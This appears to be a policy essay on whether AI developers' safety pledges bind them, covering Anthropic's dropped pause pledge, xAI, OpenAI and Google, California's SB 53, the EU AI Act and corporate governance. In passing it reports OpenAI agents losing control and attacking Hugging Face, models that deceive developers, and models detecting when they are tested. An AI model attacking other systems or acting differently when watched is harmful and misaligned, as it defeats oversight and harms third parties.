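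Some people had never trusted the policy, so the company did not lose their trust by going back on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy.

The main consequence was that people who had believed Anthropic's original pledge stopped taking its pledges at face value. Habryka and thezvi objected when employees described the company as "committed" to parts of the new policy, and suggested saying that it "intends" to follow them. One reader of thezvi's post was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic more for breaking its safety promises than OpenAI for caring less about safety in the first place. In the diversity experiment, too, dropping a program was worse than never having had one.

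### What Anthropic's revenue can and can't show

Customers showed little sign of objecting. In the weeks after the change, Gallagher put Anthropic's annualized revenue at nearly $20 billion. By the end of July it had passed $65 billion, according to a source cited by Reuters.

But revenue can triple even when a company loses sales over a dropped pledge, if enough new customers arrive for other reasons. Anthropic's models were among the best available, and programmers were adopting its coding tools rapidly. If the run rate would have reached $67 billion had Anthropic kept the pledge, dropping it cost the company $2 billion a year, and nobody outside could tell. Detecting such a loss would require a comparison, such as between sales to customers who had heard about the change and sales to similar customers who hadn't.

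Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon that week over safeguards on its models, which makes the reaction even harder to interpret. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given the company's chief executive a Friday deadline. Anthropic risked losing a $200 million contract and being blacklisted by the government, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026). An unnamed source said the timing of the policy change was unrelated to the dispute.

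Even if the timing was a coincidence, many people learned about both events at once. Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon appealed to some of the people who were angry that it had dropped its pause pledge. Thezvi criticized the company at length for dropping the pledge but gave it "meaningful points" for the stand. A customer who might have left over the pledge could have stayed because of the Pentagon dispute, and another might have left because of the threatened blacklist without ever hearing about the pledge.

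The contract was worth only about 1 percent of Anthropic's $20 billion annualized revenue, though a blacklist could have cost the company much more. Because of the contrast, Thezvi has more hope that an AI company will take a particular stand now than that it will keep a promise to take one later. His view fits the theory of time inconsistency.

### xAI, OpenAI and Google

xAI's promise was much easier to check than Anthropic's. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9 percent. xAI said that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a loss of control may be a greater risk with models that can act on their own, as coding agents do. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which just met the limit with a score of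 49 percent.

This pledge came close to meeting three of the four conditions an audience needs before it can punish a breach. It had a numerical trigger, the result was public, and xAI hadn't rewritten the text in the week before the release. xAI could still argue about which models the text covered, but the larger problem was that no audience punished the company. Gallagher reports no penalty for either model.

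When a pledge is worded less precisely, a company can deny breaking it. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classified it as having "High" cyber capability. Critics said that, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this classification required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. According to Gallagher, two critics who examined the text found it unambiguous, but no independent body could settle the matter before the release.

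OpenAI's best-known broken promise concerned computing power. In July 2023, it announced a team to work on keeping AI systems much smarter than humans under control, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. The promise was smaller than it sounded because it didn't include computing power OpenAI secured later. If OpenAI had 100 units at the time, the promise was worth 20 units, or 5 a year. If it had 300 units a year later, 5 units would be less than 2 percent of its total.

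*Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. He soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI lost an experienced researcher to a competitor and some of its reputation among people who work on AI safety, but its business continued to grow rapidly.

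Protests by Google's staff had more effect in 2018 than in 2025. In 2018, thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyze drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out several uses of AI, including weapons. In February 2025, it removed the list of prohibited uses. Two executives cited global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. Human rights groups and some employees objected, but Google didn't restore the pledge.

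Google's shares fell by about 7 percent the day after it removed its pledge. On the same afternoon as the removal, the company had also announced disappointing cloud revenue and plans to spend far more than investors expected, and those announcements are a much more likely explanation for the fall than an audience cost.

### Scores for the White House commitments

The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 carried no penalty for noncompliance, so they offer some evidence of how companies behave without one. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four indicators, including whether the company took steps to protect children. A company received a point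 for each indicator if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024.

The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Companies may have kept more than half their promises, because the scores count only actions for which there is public evidence. A company that met 80 percent of the indicators and published evidence for 65 percent of those would score 52 percent. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security. Some signatories also do little model development, so they have few weights to protect. But the scores could overstate the effect of the pledges, because a company might have done the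 same things without promising to.

The six highest-scoring companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Each scored at least 60 percent. Companies that signed in the first round also tended to do better. This fits the idea that public attention makes companies comply, since journalists and officials watch these developers most closely. But these companies also have large safety teams and the kind of models the commitments covered, so they might have scored well without that attention.

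Companies at the other end of the list seem to have faced little pressure. The White House created no system to monitor the commitments or tell the public how companies were doing. Few people would probably switch phones because of Apple's 13 percent.

### Penalties that revenue doesn't show

One reading of these cases is that audiences mostly don't punish companies for breaking their pledges. The climate study is the strongest evidence for this reading because it compares hundreds of companies. The AI cases are also consistent with it.

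Audiences may instead punish companies in ways that don't show up in revenue. People may trust the company's next promise less, turn down a job there, or support stricter regulation. The diversity experiments found this kind of reaction, and Leike's departure and the response of Anthropic's critics are real-world examples.

Such a penalty may still be too small to change a company's behavior. In the worked example, being believed was worth up to 10 and releasing the dangerous model was worth 20. Suppose breaking one pledge halves the value of every later pledge, from 10 to 5. The company would have to make four more pledges before its losses matched its gain from the release. A company that planned to make no more firm pledges would lose nothing. Anthropic now describes many of its plans as goals, so it has less need for people to trust its commitments.

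A damaged reputation can also recover. Thezvi promised in April to publicly admit he had been wrong about Anthropic if it paused for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week delay in pretraining could test that promise, though he might reasonably reply that six weeks isn't long enough or that Anthropic chose the delay freely.

Going back on a pledge also damages trust in other companies. Thezvi reports that after Anthropic's change, some observers dismissed safety commitments from every AI developer and asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. Suppose a pledge is worth 10 to each of five companies, and one company's reversal reduces this to 8 for all of them. The total loss is 10, but the company that reversed bears only 2. Even large damage to trust may therefore do little to deter the next company from going back on its word.

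Companies could provide better evidence about which reading is correct. If broken pledges hurt recruitment, for instance, more candidates should have turned down job offers from Anthropic after February 2026, particularly for safety roles. The company presumably knows whether they did. The public evidence suggests that the people who had relied on the promise reacted most strongly, while the customers and investors who could have done the most financial damage showed little sign of caring.

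## Can law and corporate structure make a safety pledge binding?

A pledge ties a company's hands only if breaking it would hurt the company, and customers and investors have so far done little to punish AI developers that broke theirs. A law can set the penalty in advance. Schelling's house buyer made his price limit credible by agreeing to forfeit $5,000 to a third party if he exceeded it. A statute can similarly require a company to pay the state a fine if it violates its safety framework. The company then risks the same fine whether or not the press reports the breach or customers object.

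Such a bet works only if the third party insists on payment, so a legal penalty depends on an official who is willing to sue. The penalty's force also depends on what the law requires. A law could require an outcome, such as keeping a model off the market until it no longer gives novices serious help with biological weapons. If the law requires only that a company follow its own framework, the company can avoid the penalty by rewriting the framework first.

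### What California's SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, makes companies' own frameworks enforceable. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

Each of these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and the risks from models it uses only internally. But the Act sets no thresholds and requires no particular safeguards, so a company that promised very little could comply easily.

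A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report a serious incident or makes a false statement the Act prohibits.

The rule on revisions leaves a large gap. A company has to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, but it doesn't need approval or have to wait before acting on the new text. If a test on Monday showed that a model had crossed a threshold, the company could raise the threshold on Tuesday and release the model on Wednesday. It might be able to publish the change after the release, although it would have to summarize its risk assessments by the time it released the model.

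SB 53 is stricter about lying than about changing a commitment. A company may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. That exception doesn't cover breaking the framework itself, so a company that sincerely misread its own rules could still owe a penalty.

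The Act also makes breaches easier to discover. Companies must send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which the public can't see. They may remove trade secrets from published documents but must keep the full versions for five years. Employees who manage the risk of serious incidents can report violations to the attorney general. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to being fired, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

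Only California's attorney general, an elected official, can sue for civil penalties under the state's frontier AI act. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), private parties have no right to sue over a breach, except for whistleblowers who face retaliation. A customer who bought a model because of a safety promise can't use the act to enforce that promise.

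A company can also choose which of its promises the Act covers. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Less than two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which was part of the voluntary policy. Falsely claiming to follow that policy might still break the rule on misleading statements, but openly abandoning a promise isn't a false claim.

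### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework seemed to require. SB 53 had turned a dispute about a company's promise into a legal one.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The company said it had used GPT-5.3-Codex's safety report to clarify ambiguous wording in the framework. OpenAI thought the extra safeguards were unnecessary unless the model could work independently over long periods. It said the model hadn't shown this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

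The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't rule out the ability and should have clarified its rules before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, found the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no SB 53 case over the model appears to have followed by early December 2026. A court was the only audience with the authority to settle what OpenAI's framework meant. But its ruling would come long after the release, and OpenAI could remove the disputed sentence in the meantime.

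Companies also have some say over when their legal duties begin. SB 53 requires a report with any "substantially modified" frontier model, but lets each developer explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Gallagher describes a possible test case from February 2026, when Google updated its Deep Think mode. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier safety evaluations applied, then mentioned additional evaluations when the Midas Project asked again. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which made the Midas Project suspect that the update had used the newer model.

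### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban. The law therefore holds a developer to a promise to withhold a model only as long as that promise stays in the developer's framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York can't enforce the law until it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

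Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits, which could make a breach more likely to be discovered. If discovery becomes likely enough, a company may keep a pledge it would otherwise break, even if the penalty stays the same. But an audit holds a company to an outcome only if the rules it checks require that outcome. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance framework because the company designed the framework to be easy to satisfy.

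The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring an outcome. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, even if they weaken or delete their own safety promises. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They write the criteria for that judgment themselves, which partly brings back the problem of self-written rules. But the Commission can challenge a weak framework in a way that California can't under SB 53.

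Gallagher would prefer an outside body to write the standards, as in accounting, where companies don't write the rules they are audited against. The policy analyst Dean Ball argues that SB 53's flexibility may be a strength, because AI is changing too quickly for legislators to know the best safeguards. This is a good reason to keep detailed test scores out of a statute. It is a weaker defense of letting companies change their rules at the last minute, since a legislature could require a waiting period without knowing which safeguards are best.

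### Are the fines large enough?

Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, or about $183 million a day. The table shows how long the company would take to bring in revenue equal to each fine. The European figure is based on Anthropic's revenue of $35 billion over the twelve months to September.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
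| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| SB 53, earlier draft | $10 million | 79 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3 percent of annual revenue | $1.05 billion | Nearly 6 days |

Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. At its adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, Anthropic would make $1 million in adjusted operating profit in a little over an hour.

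Suppose delaying a model for a month would cost Anthropic 5 percent of that month's revenue, or $280 million. To match that, California would have to win the maximum penalty for 280 separate violations. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether each day on the market would be a new one. In the worked example, an opportunist gained 20 by releasing a dangerous model. If 20 stands for this $280 million, a $1 million fine adds only about 0.07 to the penalty for breaking the pledge.

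The maximum European fine is much larger than the cost of the delay. But if the company thought it had only a one-in-four chance of paying it, the expected fine would be about $263 million, slightly less than the release was worth. A withdrawal order could be a stronger deterrent, because it would take away the sales that made the breach tempting.

A law with small fines could still influence a company. Its lawyers may object to a release that breaks a statute but not to one that only breaks a pledge in a blog post, and staff may be less willing to work on an illegal release. An investigation can also uncover information that the public would otherwise never see, and how other audiences react to it then matters more than the fine.

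### Suing over misleading statements

Consumer protection law can apply to a company's safety claims even where no AI statute does. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a group of state attorneys general (2026) warned OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. California opened an investigation and, on November 16, sued.

The suit alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about those tests. OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If the allegation is accurate, investigators obtained information that was missing from OpenAI's voluntary reports.

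According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the company also cited the technical and independent reports it had published and its stronger safeguards.

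SB 53 may not fit an attack like this well. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, though it has a separate category for some models that deceive their developers. OpenAI has asked California to expand the Act to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

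California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. That is far less than SB 53's maximum, but the total depends on how many violations a court counts. If it found 100,000 misleading communications and held both defendants responsible for each, the penalties would come to $500 million. Florida sued OpenAI in June, mainly over the safety of ChatGPT, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. It also named Sam Altman as a defendant (PPC Land, 2026), and a personal penalty could worry an executive more than one the company pays.

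The attorney general also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Unlike a fixed fine, this penalty grows with the gain from breaking the rules, but it still wouldn't deter an opportunist that expected to escape it half the time. If a release earned 20, the company would keep 10 on average. A court would have to add a penalty of more than 20 to make the release unprofitable.

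Laws against misleading statements work best on claims about what a company is doing now. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, and a court can compare that claim with what happened. A promise about the future is harder to challenge. The laws can help with hidden intentions, because a promise the company never meant to keep was deceptive from the start, but proving this usually requires internal documents. They do little about time inconsistency, because a company that meant its promise and later changed its mind may have deceived nobody.

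### What Anthropic promised its investors

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026. Under American securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus's description of the business is materially false or leaves out something important, and they generally don't have to prove that the company intended to mislead them. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argued before the filing that warnings about AI had so far cost Anthropic almost nothing, and that liability would change this.

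The prospectus still put the company's mission at its center. It used the term "Company Purpose", meaning the development of advanced AI for humanity's benefit, 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). But it added, "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". It also gave no assurance that the company's efforts to reduce catastrophic risks would succeed.

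In other passages, Anthropic warned that its models could improve too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic also described a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety, because models may detect when it is testing them. The company called safety work resource-intensive but didn't say how much it spent. That October, it had said separately that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research computing power during a sample week in July.

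This is consistent with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which promises certain precautions but doesn't guarantee that they will work. But an investor who reads both documents learns that Anthropic has a plan and that the plan may fail. If it does fail and Anthropic is sued, the company can cite the warning in its defense. The warning would help less if a specific statement, such as the one about the delay in pretraining, turned out to be false.

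Investors could claim far more than a regulator can under SB 53. Before the listing, Reuters reported that Anthropic might raise as much as $100 billion. If an offering of that size relied on a false safety claim, and the share price fell 10 percent when the truth came out, buyers would lose $10 billion, which is ten thousand times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

But investors who sue over a broken safety pledge need to show that it lost them money. If Anthropic secretly ignored a safeguard and its shares rose because the product arrived early, its shareholders would have no loss to recover. They would have a strong case only if the breach came out and the price fell, perhaps after an accident. Securities law thus makes some breaches very expensive, but usually only after the harm is done, and it protects investors more than people the model might injure.

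### Handing the decision to someone else

Governments facing the inflation problem that Kydland and Prescott described often let an independent central bank set interest rates. A politician may want low rates before an election, but the bank's governor doesn't have to run for office. An AI developer can similarly give power over safety decisions to people who gain less from a release. This works only if the company can't easily take that power back.

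Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an attempt to make safety commitments binding through corporate structure. The Trust owns a special class of shares that have no financial value but let it elect directors who are meant to form a majority of the board, though thezvi notes a complication with one of the seats. Directors who owe their positions to the Trust should find it easier to reject a profitable but dangerous release.

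Acting together, Anthropic's founders control a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, however many new shares the company sells. This arrangement will eventually end, but thezvi concludes that until then the founders will largely run the company and can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a general governance body than one focused on AI safety.

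Employees vote on such matters through a separate class of shares, and their votes are almost entirely proportional to the Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity. Those with the most votes will therefore keep a smaller part of any gain in the share price. This could make them more willing to support a costly delay, though they may also want their charities to receive more money.

*Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports the company's warning that public shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers. This protects a safety pledge from investors who want faster releases, but it equally protects the founders if they drop the pledge and shareholders object.

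Under the arrangement that the California and Delaware attorneys general accepted in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop a release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. The attorneys general also negotiated a right to advance notice of major governance changes, which would make it hard for OpenAI to weaken these rules quietly. But the two boards had nearly the same members, so one was less likely to overrule the other.

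Both developers are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Directors may therefore choose safety over profit, but they are seldom required to. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and at a private company they need 2 percent of the shares, which would be worth $40 billion at a $2 trillion valuation. At a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, so Anthropic's listing made such a suit more practical, though courts still give directors wide discretion.

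| Device | Who can use it to enforce a pledge | Who can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, through the directors they elect | The founders and employees together |
| OpenAI's Foundation | Its board and safety committee | Its board, after notice to the attorneys general |
| Public benefit status | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Shareholders, by a vote |

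None of these devices gives customers or the general public a way to enforce a pledge. Legal authority may also be hard to use. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board hadn't accused him of breaking a particular safety pledge, so the dispute wasn't a direct test of one. But a safety committee that wanted to stop a popular release would have to consider whether the staff, many of whom own shares, would take its side.

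## Why do firms avoid wording that would make backing down costly?

Courts, regulators and safety committees mostly hold an AI developer to wording it chose itself, so that wording determines much of what the developer could lose by backing down.

A 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments described how the leading developers' commitments differed from the start. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to deploy a model only if the model's risk score, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Google DeepMind listed possible safeguards but didn't say which danger level called for which, so it could decide case by case. If all three had later released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a critic could have quoted the rule that OpenAI or Anthropic had broken, but Google DeepMind could have answered that it had used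 its judgment, as it had said it would.

Anthropic has softened its language. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment", while its February 2026 announcement of version 3 called it a "voluntary framework". Both descriptions are accurate, but it is easier to accuse a company of breaking a commitment than of departing from a framework.

### The price of a firm promise

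In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, a company has a 30 percent chance of building a dangerous model and could earn 20 by releasing it. The company can now choose between a firm pledge, with a trigger that outsiders can check, and a loose one. The firm pledge wins more trust, but it also makes a breach easier for outsiders to prove.

| | Loose pledge | Firm pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from being believed | 4 | 8 |
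| Average penalty for a breach | 5 | 25 |
| Opportunist's best payoff | 8.5, by breaking it | 8, by keeping it |
| Honest company's payoff if false alarms cost it 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Honest company's payoff if false alarms cost it 2 | 4 | 6 |

The opportunist prefers the loose pledge, which brings 4 + 0.3 × (20 − 5) = 8.5. The firm gets some trust and can still release the model at little risk.

An honest company may choose the same loose wording so that it can ignore false alarms. If responding to them would cost it 5 on average, it also does better with the loose pledge. Outsiders then see two equally vague documents and can't tell which came from the honest company.

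If false alarms lowered its payoff by only 2, the honest company would switch to the firm pledge. If audiences noticed this and stopped giving any credit for loose pledges, the opportunist would get 4.5 from a loose pledge that it planned to break, 6 from no pledge, and 8 from a firm pledge that it kept, so it would make a firm pledge too. Loose pledges persist in this example because audiences reward them, and audiences have some reason to do so as long as honest companies also make them.

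### When weaker penalties help the sender

A company might also prefer that nobody be able to make promises with very high audience costs. Sawada and colleagues show that lowering the ceiling on audience costs can leave the sender better off. The table illustrates this with the defender's payoffs under two ceilings, using the version of the island example where two-thirds of challengers could be deterred.

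| Share of defenders who are strong | Payoff | Ceiling of 0.6 | Ceiling of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | Strong type | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| | Weak type | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| | Average | 1.55 | 1.57 |
| 50 percent | Strong type | 1.46 | 0.81 |
| | Weak type | 0 | 0.07 |
| | Average | 0.73 | 0.44 |

When 90 percent of defenders are strong, every weak defender makes the same speech as the strong ones under either ceiling. Challengers therefore can't use the speech to tell weak defenders from strong ones, and the 52 percent who stay away do so because most defenders are strong. The audience cost only hurts weak defenders when a challenger calls their bluff, so a lower ceiling reduces their losses without making strong defenders worse off.

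The result reverses when only half of defenders are strong. At a ceiling of 0.6, two in nine weak defenders bluff and 43 percent of challengers stay away. At 0.1, bluffing carries so little penalty that every weak defender does it, and only 19 percent of challengers stay away. Strong defenders lose almost half their payoff because they no longer have a good way to show that they are strong.

A lower ceiling on how binding a speech can be helps a weak defender only if it applies to everyone. If the weak defender made a milder speech on its own, strong defenders would make more binding ones and expose its weakness. In AI, the right to revise a safety framework may work as such a ceiling, since all twelve published frameworks contain it. No company looks unusually evasive for including it, and it reduces the penalty for any company that later backs down.

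The average payoff in the table is the right measure for a defender who doesn't yet know which type it will be. The founders of an AI company may be in that position, because they can't be sure who will run the company in five years or how tempting a release will look. A well-trusted developer could therefore prefer weak penalties even if it doesn't currently plan to break its word. But Sawada and colleagues model threats rather than safety commitments. They also count only the sender's payoff, so the public has no reason to share the company's preference.

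### Anthropic's case for flexibility

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer, later led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's policy, according to GovAI. He argues that a rigid promise helps prevent wrong decisions only if its author predicted the future well, and otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he isn't neutral, but he gives specific examples.

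He counts the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons as a partial success for the old policy. Building them required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he thinks Anthropic wouldn't have made them so robust without a published goal that was difficult but achievable.

The next set of goals included protecting models from theft by government-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance they would need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to provide it in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same. He compares a useful target to a runner's personal best and the old policy's distant targets to a world record. He thinks staff who face an impossible goal either waste effort on long shots or look for ways to satisfy its wording.

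A fixed trigger is also risky because the limits of current testing make false alarms more likely. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes an ideal experiment in which novices would try to build and release a biological weapon with an AI model's help. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use easier tests, and some set their triggers early to leave a margin for error. A model may also pass a test because it has memorized similar problems.

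Anthropic's experience shows how long the uncertainty can last. In May 2025, it turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, Karnofsky said Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that had paused in May could have waited most of a year without being able to show others that the pause was justified. Karnofsky thinks that other developers would have treated such a pause as an opportunity and that Anthropic would have looked alarmist.

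Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The remark also appears in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

If Anthropic's stated reasons are its real ones, it should avoid fixed promises mainly where the science is unsettled or where acting alone would help rivals. It should be willing to bind itself elsewhere.

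### The critics' reply

Anthropic's critics complain that its promise to pause was supposed to hold under pressure. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by thezvi, says the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it "when the environment is not favourable". According to thezvi, who is also a critic, almost nobody thinks Anthropic should pause simply because it once said it would.

Competition is a large part of what makes releasing a dangerous model tempting, so a promise that lapses when competitors race ahead is likely to lapse when it is most needed. This criticism isn't entirely fair to Anthropic, because one developer's pause may achieve little if a rival releases a similar model a month later.

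Thezvi also argues that a company whose promise depends on its rivals should say so clearly. Anthropic's policy did mention rivals. According to GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and the second version broadened this exception into the clause on competitors described earlier. GovAI concludes that the promises were always conditional in principle, but thezvi thinks readers reasonably understood the clause to be a last resort.

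Some Anthropic employees encouraged the stronger reading. When a critic complained that the policy didn't explain when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear". He has since said he meant only that the policy stated the conditions, and that he didn't promise they would never change. Someone deciding whether to trust the company could easily have missed that distinction.

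Karnofsky's own writing creates a similar difficulty. The definition in his September 2024 primer included a promise to delay deployment or development if safeguards weren't ready, and Karnofsky (2024) repeated it in December. By February 2025, he had joined Anthropic full-time and begun pushing for the change that became version 3.

Karnofsky replies that he always saw if-then commitments mainly as a way to develop ideas for regulation. The primer also suggested an escape clause that a company could use if a developer that ignored the rules was close to building more capable models. Even Oliver Habryka, one of the harshest critics, accepts that Karnofsky described a weaker kind of commitment than his colleagues did. Karnofsky's position therefore changed less than the quotations suggest. But in the primer, companies would normally delay, with an exception for competition, and version 3 comes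 close to reversing this.

Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that it is bad to loosen a promise. A public that punishes every change of mind will sometimes punish good ones, but a public that followed his advice would impose no penalty for breaking a promise as such. It would criticize a dangerous release no more than if the company had never promised anything, so the promise would no longer tie the company's hands. Thezvi describes the mechanism that would be lost as "if you break the commitments, people will get mad at you".

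### Reasons not to find a threshold

Commitments that trigger expensive measures may also affect what a company admits about its models. GovAI reports Anthropic's argument that its old policy created a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds, because Anthropic would then have to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure of this kind, though he doesn't think Anthropic reached any unreasonable conclusions.

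Suppose a company will eventually lose 40 if its model has crossed a threshold and it fails to declare this. If declaring it means a pause that costs 30, the company should do so only if it is at least 75 percent sure, but if it means publishing a report that costs 2, being 5 percent sure is enough. A scientist who is 60 percent sure would stay silent in the first case and speak up in the second. The company can therefore avoid the pause without anyone lying, by demanding more proof when a declaration would be expensive.

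Schools have the same problem when teachers' pay depends on the grades they award. A school can stop linking pay to grades, or it can have someone else mark the exams. Anthropic has mostly done the first, by removing the automatic consequences. The argument supports the second just as well. An outside body that decided whether a model had crossed a threshold would have no reason to avoid finding that it had, and the company could keep its promise to act on that finding.

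In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. This fits the argument about incentives, because by then meeting the threshold didn't automatically stop anything. GovAI notes that the February version of this threshold, two years of AI progress in one year, matches the old policy's definition of its highest threshold for AI research. Under the old policy, the same announcement would have required either safeguards that Karnofsky considered unachievable in time or a pause, unless Anthropic used its escape clause.

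We can't know whether Anthropic would have made the announcement under those rules. If not, the old promise was keeping the public from information it needed. If so, the February revision let the company avoid a pause about nine months later. Either way, the promise looks like a poor way to tie Anthropic's hands.

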